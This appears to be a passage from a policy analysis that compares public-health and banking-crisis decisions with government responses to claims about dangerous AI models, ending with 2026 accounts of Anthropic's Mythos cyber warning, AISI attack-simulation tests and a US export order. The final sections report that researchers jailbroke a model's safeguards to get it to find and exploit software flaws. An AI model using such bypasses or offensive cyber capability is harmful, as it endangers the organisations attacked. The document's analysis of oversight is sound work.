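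The three-month limit has worked well as a reminder, because it makes somebody look at the evidence again, and a measure cannot continue just because officials forgot about it. It has been less effective at ending measures. WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014, and it was still in force in late 2023. The Regulations do not allow temporary recommendations to continue past the second World Health Assembly after a declaration, which for polio was in 2015, but WHO has kept renewing them. The committee argued that relaxing could undo decades of work when eradication was close. That may be right, but a ministry that never wanted to lift a restriction could make a similar argument.

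### What false alarms and delays cost

The four older cases are too few to show how often WHO or a government errs in either direction, but they give some idea of the consequences of each kind of error.

The clearest estimate of the harm from delay comes from the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone. Kucharski and colleagues (2015) used a model to estimate that extra treatment beds prevented about 57,000 cases there, and that opening them a month earlier would have prevented about 12,500 more. An earlier declaration would not necessarily have made the beds available sooner. But when cases double every few weeks, a response that starts a month late faces many more cases.

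A false alarm costs money and sometimes harms people's health, as in 1976, and it may make people less willing to believe the next warning. Nobody has cleanly measured this loss of trust for the 1976 programme, but French data from after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic are suggestive. The French government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, and fewer than one person in ten took it. The next winter, ordinary flu vaccination among elderly and chronically ill people fell from about 60 percent to about 52 percent, and it kept falling for several years. The pandemic campaign is a likely cause, but arguments over vaccine safety may have mattered as much.

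Research on storms is more direct, but its findings are mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US regions with different rates of false tornado warnings. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people. Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed coastal residents after two hurricanes had missed South Carolina and found that the first false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated for the second. People may forgive a hurricane forecast because they can see on television that the storm was real and turned away. A hospital manager who repaired systems because of a secret claim about a model would have no comparable evidence that the threat was real.

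Suppose that, in the worked example, a false alarm leads a fifth of hospitals to ignore the next warning, and that this raises Restrict's loss on a true claim from 30 to 44. At a 20 percent chance that the claim is true, the ministry then loses 2.8 points more on the next claim. Restrict already loses 5 points on an overstated claim, and adding the 2.8 raises the probability above which Restrict is better than Allow from about 7 to about 10 percent. If the distrust lasted for the next five claims, that threshold would rise to about 21 percent, and Allow would narrowly become the best choice at 20 percent. So the ministry should care more about how long distrust lasts than about whether one false alarm embarrasses it. The calculation leaves out the damage that a missed warning would also do to trust.

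### Where the comparison with AI fails

Health officials rarely have to rely on one laboratory's result for long. Article 46 of the International Health Regulations obliges states to help move samples across borders for verification. In May 2026 WHO's declaration at first listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test by Congo's national research institute was negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and laboratories elsewhere built their own tests within days, regardless of what the Chinese government chose to share.

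Nobody can do this with an unreleased AI model, because the only copy is on the developer's servers and testers get whatever access the developer allows. The comparison holds better after release, when anyone with an account can try to repeat a jailbreak.

An outbreak is also hard to hide, because patients turn up in hospitals and travellers fall ill abroad. A government that tries to conceal one for fear of travel bans usually fails in the end. An unreleased model leaves no similar public evidence, so the unofficial reports that Article 9 allows for would have to come from employees or from the few outsiders with early access.

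The discloser's motives also differ. A state that reports an outbreak usually stands to lose trade and tourism, so its report is credible for the same reason as a drug company's bad news about its own drug. A developer may gain investors or useful regulation by raising the alarm. The Regulations can call for reports on weak evidence because few states would exaggerate an epidemic. A ministry that invited reports from developers on the same terms would need to check them more sceptically.

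Officials dealing with AI have two advantages, though. Ebola spreads while a committee deliberates, but a model that stays on its developer's servers cannot help outside attackers unless somebody steals it, and delaying its release by a week costs some sales. Also, WHO can only advise governments, which often ignore it, while a ministry with the right legal power can stop a release with one order to one company. Such an order would work far better than a recommendation if the claim were true, but would cost the company far more if it were overstated.

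## Financial crisis interventions

When a bank tells its supervisors on a Friday that it may not be able to open on Monday, they have even less time than the ministry in the worked example, and the bank wants something from them. But the supervisors have the legal power to inspect its books, while the ministry has no such power over an AI model. Banking crises therefore give some idea of how much better officials decide when they have access.

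### Why supervisors rely on the bank's own figures

A bank borrows money that depositors and lenders can take back quickly, and puts it into loans and securities that pay out over years. If too many people want their money at once, the bank has to sell those assets in a hurry. It is *illiquid* if its assets are worth more than its debts but it cannot turn those assets into cash in time, and *insolvent* if its assets are worth less than its debts. A loan can save an illiquid bank, but it will not make an insolvent bank solvent.

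Central bankers take their rule for lending in a panic from Walter Bagehot, a nineteenth-century English journalist. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* quotes a modern version: central banks should lend early and freely to solvent firms, against good collateral and at high rates. Collateral is property the lender can keep if the borrower does not repay. The post warns against lending to insolvent firms, because their losses tend to grow while they stay open. A secured loan to an insolvent firm also lets the quickest depositors leave with all their money and puts the central bank ahead of the firm's other creditors.

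To follow Bagehot's rule, officials must know what a bank's assets are worth when hardly anybody is buying them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers reported assets of about $600 billion and debts of $572 billion at the end of August 2008. If it had overvalued its assets by just 5 percent, it was insolvent. An audit that accurate takes weeks, and a run can empty a bank in days. The bank's managers know the assets best, but the rule gives them a reason to describe any trouble as a temporary shortage of cash. Managers of solvent and insolvent banks would both say this, so officials can learn little from it.

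Unlike a dangerous AI capability, a bank's troubles can also get worse because people talk about them. If depositors hear that a sound bank is in difficulty, they may withdraw enough money to ruin it.

### Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In March 2008, Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest US investment bank, was running out of cash. It had lost more than $10 billion of it, over 80 percent, in a single day (The Tech, 2008). On the evening of March 13, Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, joined a conference call with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve's board, according to his Senate testimony (Geithner, 2008). A few days earlier, the SEC's chairman had expressed "a good deal of comfort" about the capital of the large investment banks.

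Bear Stearns's own officials blamed its trouble on a sudden shortage of cash, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns*. On Friday the Federal Reserve lent the firm money through the bank JPMorgan Chase. The loan was meant to get Bear Stearns through the day so that the firm and government officials could look for alternatives over the weekend, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*.

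This interim measure backfired. Investors took it as a sign that Bear Stearns was finished, and neither the companies nor the Federal Reserve disclosed the loan's size or length, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. By Friday evening officials were telling the firm to find a buyer before Monday. JPMorgan agreed to pay $2 a share, later raised to $10, for stock that had traded at $171 the year before. The Federal Reserve took on the risk of about $29 billion of Bear Stearns's assets.

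A ministry's interim measures would also reveal information to anyone who saw them. If it suddenly restricted one model, thieves would know which developer to break into.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were government-sponsored companies that bought or guaranteed much of the country's mortgage debt. As late as July 2008, their regulator said they had adequate capital. According to Swagel (2009), a Treasury economist at the time, that was true under a legal definition that counted tax credits the companies could use only once they were profitable again. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wanted to know whether they were solvent, so the Treasury hired a team from the investment bank Morgan Stanley to go through their books. Within a few weeks, the team reported that both looked deeply insolvent.

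The regulator's examiners were slow to accept this. Swagel thought they found it hard to admit that firms they had overseen for years had gone so wrong. The government took control of both companies on September 7. The examiners had always had access to the companies, but access alone had not been enough. The government changed its mind because a new team had several weeks to examine a different question, whether the companies could pay their debts.

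### Lehman and AIG, September 2008

Officials had a weekend to decide what to do about Lehman. On Friday, September 12, experts from the biggest banks met at the New York Fed and could not agree whether the firm was solvent, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. The experts were not neutral, because their employers might have to buy Lehman or lose money if it failed. The British bank Barclays nearly bought it, but British regulators would not let the deal go ahead without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two to arrange. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

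The Treasury thought Lehman's managers had had plenty of time to raise money and other firms had had time to prepare. Swagel admits that officials missed two things. A money market fund, which savers treated much like a bank account, had lent Lehman so much that its shares fell below their fixed price. Foreign investors were unprepared for the US government to let such a firm fail. Savers withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds in two weeks, and large companies told the Treasury they could not borrow.

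On Tuesday, September 16, the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an emergency loan. AIG had $1 trillion in assets, insured the returns of large retirement funds and guaranteed bank loans. Money markets had lent even more to it than to Lehman. Officials knew much more about who would suffer if AIG failed than about what AIG was worth. Swagel says AIG proved a "black hole" for public money, and that a later analysis might find the rescue had cost more than it saved.

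The Treasury probably misjudged the harm from Lehman's failure more than it misjudged Lehman itself. This supports the advice in the section on robust decision making to spend the first days estimating how bad an attack would be.

### How the Treasury arrived at $700 billion

After Bear Stearns, Swagel and another official, Neel Kashkari, had drafted a plan for a worse crisis, the "break the glass" memo. In it they proposed a $500 billion fund. They explained that outside economists expected US financial firms to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and that the fund, together with private money, would roughly offset those losses. The Treasury put the memo aside because Congress would not have approved such a fund while the economy was still growing.

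In September 2008 the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion for what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). A spokeswoman told Forbes that the figure was "not based on any particular data point" (quoted in Malcolm, 2008, *You won't believe where that $700-billion bailout figure came from*). Kashkari explained in Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018) that officials had repeatedly underestimated the crisis and expected only one chance to ask, so Paulson based the request on how much he thought Congress might grant.

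The $700 billion figure was less arbitrary than it sounds. Estimates of losses from bad home loans at the time ranged from $500 billion to $1 trillion, according to Grech (2008). The figure was also a ceiling rather than a forecast. The Treasury could leave part of the money unspent with little harm, but if the fund had been too small, the Treasury would have had to go back to Congress during a panic. A round number is reasonable under those conditions, but officials should explain how they chose it.

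The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent that day. Congress passed an amended version on October 3. To get the money, Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, had told Congress that the economy was close to collapse. Swagel believes this public alarm must have added to the fall in spending that followed, though he thinks spending would probably have frozen anyway. When a government has to alarm the public before it can act, the alarm itself can do economic harm.

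The Treasury had planned to buy mortgage securities from the banks but dropped the plan within days of the vote. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), an account by Treasury officials involved in the decision, explains that there were more than 20,000 different securities to price and that even small test auctions could not have started before December. The Treasury instead offered $250 billion for shares in the banks. Any qualifying bank could sell shares to the government, in an amount between 1 and 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets and no more than $25 billion.

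This plan did not require anyone to value mortgage securities. Healthy banks could also take the money, so accepting it did not mark a bank as weak. Jester and colleagues say taxpayers made a profit overall. The ministry in the worked example could look for similar measures that would be useful whether or not the developer's claim was true, such as paying every hospital to repair its software.

### Could the Federal Reserve have saved Lehman?

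Bernanke has said that the Federal Reserve could not legally lend to Lehman because the firm did not have enough collateral. The law allowed emergency loans to nonbank firms only if the loans were "secured to the satisfaction" of the lending Reserve Bank. The economist Laurence Ball (2016) disputes Bernanke's claim in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, after studying documents from two inquiries that could compel evidence.

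Ball first considers the worst possible run on Lehman, whose assets and debts were each worth about $570 billion on a realistic valuation. About $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year. If Lehman had to repay the rest at once and could sell nothing, it would have needed to borrow $455 billion, and it would have had $570 billion of assets to pledge. Ball thinks it would actually have needed about $88 billion to keep going for weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Federal Reserve lending programme would have accepted as collateral.

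Ball also found no sign in the records that officials had examined Lehman's collateral before it failed or that legal doubts had held them back. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to prepare, and did not mention collateral. He first gave the legal explanation on October 7. In 2010 he said he regretted not being more straightforward in the earlier testimony. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission asked him for the collateral shortfall in dollars, but he did not provide it.

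Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision, although the law gave that authority to the Federal Reserve. Critics had attacked Paulson over earlier rescues, and he said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Ball also thinks that officials underestimated the damage.

Money and Banking's two economists reply that collateral is the wrong test and that Lehman's solvency matters more. They doubt Lehman was solvent, since it had shown its books to possible buyers around the world for months and found almost none. They cite an estimate by Cline and Gagnon, who argue in *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives* that officials in effect followed Bagehot's rule, because the firms they rescued were arguably solvent. They add that the whole financial system was more than $900 billion short of capital by the end of July 2008, so saving Lehman would probably only have delayed the crisis.

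| Source | Lehman's net worth in September 2008 |
|---|---|
| Lehman's accounts for August 31 | $28 billion |
| Ball | between –$2 billion and $13 billion |
| Cline and Gagnon | between –$100 billion and –$200 billion |

Ball makes a good case that nobody did the calculations, and the reply does not really answer that because it is about whether a loan to Lehman would have been wise. The evidence on that question is much less clear, since economists with years to study Lehman still differed by at least $98 billion over what it was worth. Officials could not have settled its solvency in a weekend, but they could have checked the collateral, because a lender needs to value only what the borrower pledges.

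According to The New York Review of Books, some New York Fed staff thought Lehman was solvent enough to save, but later said their view never reached the top. The article's writer was sceptical of this account. If it is right, the Lehman case resembles the swine flu decision of 1976, when experts' doubts were lost as advice passed up through the government.

### The 2009 stress test

By early 2009 the US government had put money into hundreds of banks, but investors still did not trust the banks' accounts or the supervisors' assurances. In February supervisors began a *stress test* of the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the banking system. They estimated how much more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) each would need to stay well capitalised until the end of 2010 if the economy did much worse than forecasters expected, rather than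 trying to prove that each bank was sound.

Bernanke (2009) describes the method in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave days after the results came out:

1. Supervisors wrote two scenarios for the economy. One followed the average forecast, and the other had higher unemployment and a steeper fall in house prices.
2. Each bank estimated its own losses and earnings in both scenarios.
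3. Examiners looked for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions, and made the banks correct them.
4. Supervisors compared banks with similar loans and ran their own statistical models on data that every bank had to supply in the same format.

The 2009 stress tests of US banks took more than 150 examiners and analysts ten weeks. Supervisors normally keep examination results secret, but this time they published the method and then the results for each bank. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains that they thought openness would reduce uncertainty more than secrecy would.

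In the worse scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. Their loans would lose 9.1 percent of their value, more than in any two years since 1920. As of the end of 2008, ten of the banks needed another $185 billion of capital in total. They had since raised or arranged most of it and had six months to find the remaining $75 billion.

The stress test made the banks' claims checkable because every bank took the same one. A bank that expected unusually small losses on its credit cards stood out, and outsiders could compare the published loss rates with their own estimates. The International Monetary Fund's figures implied losses of about 8 percent, and a rating agency's implied about 9.5 percent over two years. But the test covered only the risks that supervisors had put into it, and they left out sudden runs, which had brought down both Bear Stearns and Lehman.

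Publishing the capital shortfalls could have started runs on the ten banks that had them. To prevent this, the Treasury promised to provide the capital if private investors would not, by buying shares that could convert into common stock. The promise also protected the test's accuracy, because supervisors who feared that bad news would destroy a bank would have been tempted to report no shortfall.

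The evidence that the test helped is encouraging but thin. All ten banks promised to fill their capital gaps on time, and several planned to sell new shares or borrow without a government guarantee. Kashkari, who ran TARP, dates the turning point to the publication of the results. But bank shares had already reached their lowest point in March, and he attributes the recovery to people knowing that the government stood behind the economy. The test and the promise of capital came at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the published figures.

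A backstop could also help the ministry when an outsider makes the claim and the developer wants Allow. If developers of dangerous models cheat on the 90 percent test half the time, the test is worth only 0.2 points per claim, as an earlier section showed. If the ministry promised to compensate any developer whose model it blocked, and this cut cheating to one in ten, the test would be worth about 2.6 points per claim. It would confirm about 24 claims in every hundred, so the ministry could spend up to about 10 points on each confirmed claim and still be better off. But the promise might attract claims from developers whose models nobody wants to buy.

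### The systemic risk exception

During the 2008 crisis, officials often had to work out who had the authority to make a decision while they were making it. US law does specify who decides on one kind of bank rescue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so depositors with more than $250,000 may lose money. Since 1991 the law has allowed an exception if this approach would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and another approach would avoid or reduce the harm.

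The procedure has several steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) sets out:

- At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing.
- The Treasury Secretary decides, after consulting the President, and must document the reasons and notify Congress within three days.
- The FDIC recovers any loss through a special charge on banks.
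- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviews the decision.
- The failed bank's regulator reports to Congress on how it supervised the bank, a duty that Congress added recently.

Officials have used the exception six times, five of them during the 2008–2009 crisis. In three cases the planned measure never took effect, and only two cases caused the FDIC a loss. Officials also used the exception, which was meant for failing banks, to guarantee the debts of any bank that wanted a guarantee, and in 2010 Congress limited it to banks that have already failed.

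Requiring two agencies to agree seems a good protection against false alarms, but how much it helps depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two agencies independently judge the developer's claim in the worked example, and each would support Block for 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of overstated ones.

| Rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| One agency decides between Block and Allow | 5.8 |
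| Block if both agencies support it, otherwise Allow | 5.6 |
| Block if both support it, Restrict if they disagree, Allow if neither does | 3.8 |

Requiring two agencies to approve an intervention is hardly better than requiring one if nothing happens when they disagree. The improvement comes from taking a middle course in those cases. If the agencies share their evidence and reason alike, they will seldom disagree, and even that improvement disappears.

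### March 2023

On Friday, March 10, 2023, California closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the sixteenth-largest bank in the country, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. New York closed Signature Bank on Sunday. About 88 percent of SVB's deposits and 67 percent of Signature's were above the insurance limit. Later that Sunday the Treasury Secretary invoked the systemic risk exception for both banks, and the FDIC protected every deposit.

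GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) describes how officials gathered evidence over the weekend. The two agencies and a third regulator asked banks for current figures on withdrawals and cash, and watched the market prices that show how risky investors think banks are. They found that other banks with many uninsured deposits were struggling to meet withdrawals. Treasury staff read the banks' public filings, which were ten weeks old, and spoke to asset managers and a venture capital trade association. Many venture-backed companies kept their money at SVB, so the association had a stake in the outcome, as did the bankers who judged Lehman. Both boards then voted unanimously.

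The agencies gave six grounds for their recommendation, from withdrawals at other banks to harm to the wider economy. These are better read as one argument than as six pieces of evidence, because if the run had not spread, there would have been little reason to expect the other problems they listed, such as the shortage of cash, the cuts in lending and the missed payrolls. The direct evidence that the run was spreading was fairly good, because supervisors could see withdrawals at other banks.

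The FDIC estimates that protecting the uninsured deposits cost $16.7 billion, and it charged 110 banks to recover the money. GAO concluded that the decision probably helped to prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week and levelled off the week after. But the Federal Reserve announced a new lending programme for banks on the day of the decision, and GAO could not separate the effects of the two measures. The cost of insuring against default by similar banks kept rising until the end of March.

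The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that officials intervened too readily, since the failure of two medium-sized banks alone would have posed little risk and others might have withstood the withdrawals. It also notes that large depositors now have less reason to watch how much risk their banks take. The survival of the other banks does not show that the intervention was needed, because they would also have survived if the alarm was false.

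Supervisors also had years to prevent the crisis. GAO found in April 2023 that they knew of problems at SVB and Signature but did not escalate them in time, according to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). From 2019 to 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with 33 percent for a typical similar bank. The FDIC had repeatedly criticised Signature's cash management since 2018. In the terms of adaptive planning, supervisors had signposts but no trigger that forced them to act.

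### What carries over to AI

The stress test is the most useful model for AI, but it depended on powers the ministry lacks. Supervisors could order 19 banks to hand over detailed loan data in a standard form, and their examiners already worked inside the banks. Bernanke said outsiders without that access could not have done the same analysis. Supervisors could also draw on records of loan losses going back to 1920, but nobody has comparable records of attacks that used AI models.

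In a smaller version, the ministry could write one test, such as an attack on a simulated hospital network, and ask every leading developer to run it while an official watches. The results would show whether the model in question is much more dangerous than its rivals, which matters more to the choice between Restrict and Block than its score alone. The developers would have to agree, or the government would need a law that compels them. Officials would also have to prepare the test before any disclosure, since the ministry would have only four weeks, compared with the supervisors' ten.

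Bank supervisors also had evidence that did not come from the bank. Its share price, the cost of insuring its debts and the pace of withdrawals all gave some warning, but there are no such signals for an unreleased AI model. Supervisors knew which way to correct a bank's figures because nearly every bank wants to look sound, whereas an AI developer may overstate or understate its model's capabilities.

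But legal access prevented few of these failures. The SEC supervised Bear Stearns, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had examined them for years, and the supervisors of SVB and Signature had listed the weaknesses that later caused the banks to fail. A law giving the ministry access to developers' files would help with the next claim only if someone had the time to read the files and a duty to act on what they found.

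The automatic review is easier to copy than the access, but GAO has to examine a decision only when officials use the exception. No rule would have required a review if the Treasury Secretary had refused to rescue SVB's depositors and the run had spread. A ministry copying this arrangement should also review the claims it decided not to act on. Otherwise, its reviewers would see only possible false alarms and would miss the warnings it wrongly dismissed.

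## The 2026 AI cases: the April warning to banks and the June export order

In April 2026, US officials responded to a private warning from Anthropic by calling in the heads of big banks. In June, they responded to a report from Amazon by ordering Anthropic to keep two of its models from foreigners. The April response had little downside and made sense even if the warning was exaggerated. The June order took a widely used model away from everyone for 18 days, and officials could have run the most informative test before issuing it.

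### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

By late March, Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that an unreleased model called Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Fortune had also obtained an unpublished company blog post, which called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic also briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

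On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Notice & Comment reports that Anthropic's tests had found thousands of unknown flaws, including one that nobody had noticed for 27 years.

In the terms of the worked example, Anthropic had already chosen Restrict, and the government mainly had to decide whom to warn. According to Fortune (2026), some security experts and open-source developers wanted a full release instead, so that every defender could use the model. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab was struck by how much depended on a few private companies that do not answer to the public.

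### The meeting of April 7

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). JPMorgan, whose chief executive could not attend, was the only bank in Project Glasswing at that point, so none of the five banks at the meeting could try the model.

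The officials' warning was more believable because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic and had little reason to advertise its product. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Some of Bloomberg's sources also took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the banking system and unrelated to the dispute.

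On Fox News that Friday, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Those terms set no expiry date and no specific condition for ending the restriction.

According to Notice & Comment, the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, which could hurt the banks. Directors have a legal duty to respond to serious warnings, and investors can sue if a company's public filings leave out an important risk that its managers knew about. If attackers broke into one of the five banks, its lawyers and its accusers would argue over what Bessent and Powell had said, without a written record to settle the dispute.

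Notice & Comment proposes that officials send each bank a confidential written summary, which the bank would pass to its board's risk committee. Officials may prefer not to write things down because courts can demand the documents and later officials may feel bound by them. But the banks' lawyers were already writing their own versions, which the officials could not correct. A summary would also let reviewers later compare what officials told the banks with what the model turned out to do.

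### Governments that could test the model

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the first set of tasks, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI reported that no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them.

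AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This result is more useful to officials than a verdict of "dangerous" or "safe" because it suggests whom to warn first. Large banks are probably among the better-defended targets, so a small hospital or a town's water company may have needed the April warning more.

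In the United States, CISA, the agency with the duty to warn such organisations, still lacked access to Mythos Preview two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI was reportedly testing the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but it is unclear whether this delayed its access. When a government's access, skill and responsibility for the public are in three different offices, the people who must give the advice cannot test the claim.

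### Governments that could not

Most other governments had to respond without any test of their own. On April 22 Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, confirmed a meeting with the central bank, the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The meeting was meant to start a discussion without reaching firm conclusions immediately, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (FSA, 2026). *Mythos threat* (Surabhi, 2026) reported that India's finance minister met bank chiefs and central bank officials the next day.

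Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, said that banks there understood the threat but could not test which flaws the model would find in their systems. He wanted the European Commission and governments to ask Anthropic or the US government for access (Canepa, 2026, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). When euro-area finance ministers discussed the model on May 4, no European government had access to it, according to The Next Web, which presumably did not count Britain's testers. The White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more organisations.

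The three Japanese banks therefore turned to Washington for access. They raised it with Bessent at a meeting on May 12, and the US side said it would consider the request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. By late May the Indian technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were checking their software for flaws that Mythos could find, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

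Supervisors without access to the model could still give useful orders. On July 7, while euro-zone banks were still excluded from Mythos, the European Central Bank (ECB) gave them until October 31 to submit plans for defending against AI-enabled attacks. It told them to protect systems that face the internet, repair flaws faster and replace ageing technology, and it postponed a separate survey to free up their staff. Canepa reported in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* that the Bank of England's governor called the ECB's approach sensible but said his own was "not about issuing edicts".

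The supervisor whose banks could not test the model set a firmer deadline than the one in a country with a public test result. Different habits of supervision may explain this better than access to the model does. The European Central Bank did not need to know whether Anthropic had exaggerated, because faster repairs are useful either way. But a general instruction does not identify which of a bank's thousands of programs to check first, as such access would have.

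### What later checks found

Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in *exploiting* them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On June 11 the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on both skills.

The evidence on exploitation is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, partly because both scored near the maximum on the benchmarks used in early comparisons.

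The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations were also searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and reported four false positives. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that the model did better than the AI tools the maintainers already used.

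Anthropic's claim was therefore right about exploitation but may have been overstated about discovery. A bank has to prepare differently for each, because better exploitation gives it less time to install a repair after a flaw becomes public, while better discovery gives it more flaws to repair. Anthropic later said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws.

When AISI tested the model again, a newer version became the first to complete all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. These included a second network that AISI had earlier reported Mythos Preview could not finish. Epoch AI lists this stronger version as the one that Glasswing partners received on April 7. AISI's first published results therefore seem to describe an earlier version than the one already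 in use, and they probably understated what the version in use could do. Officials who get access to a model should ask whether it is the same one that customers will have.

AI cyber capabilities were also improving faster than AISI had expected. In November 2025 AISI estimated that they doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

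### The export order

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and only vetted Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Amazon's researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how to exploit a flaw. The dates that follow come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

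| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order and switches off both models for all customers |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Outsiders have had to piece together the reasons from what unnamed officials and the company have said.

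**The administration's case.** A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. They also said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, and that the company did not take the government's concerns seriously enough. Officials in three departments thought Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* adds that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users dangerous capabilities were imminent.

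People close to Anthropic dispute much of this. One told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) relays a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. Both accounts could be true, because a company can refuse to withdraw a product and still offer to fix it.

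The complaint about Anthropic's attitude deserves some weight because the government would depend on the company to watch for misuse and repair its safeguards. But a company's manner on the phone is poor evidence of how dangerous its model is. If the government issues an order in response to both the company's attitude and the model's danger, it should specify which one the order is meant to correct.

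The jailbreak does not fully explain the order, which named only foreign nationals even though a jailbreak works just as well for an American. The order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners already used with fewer safeguards. A single unnamed source told Semafor that the restrictions were partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). That would explain both the focus on foreign nationals and the inclusion of Mythos 5.

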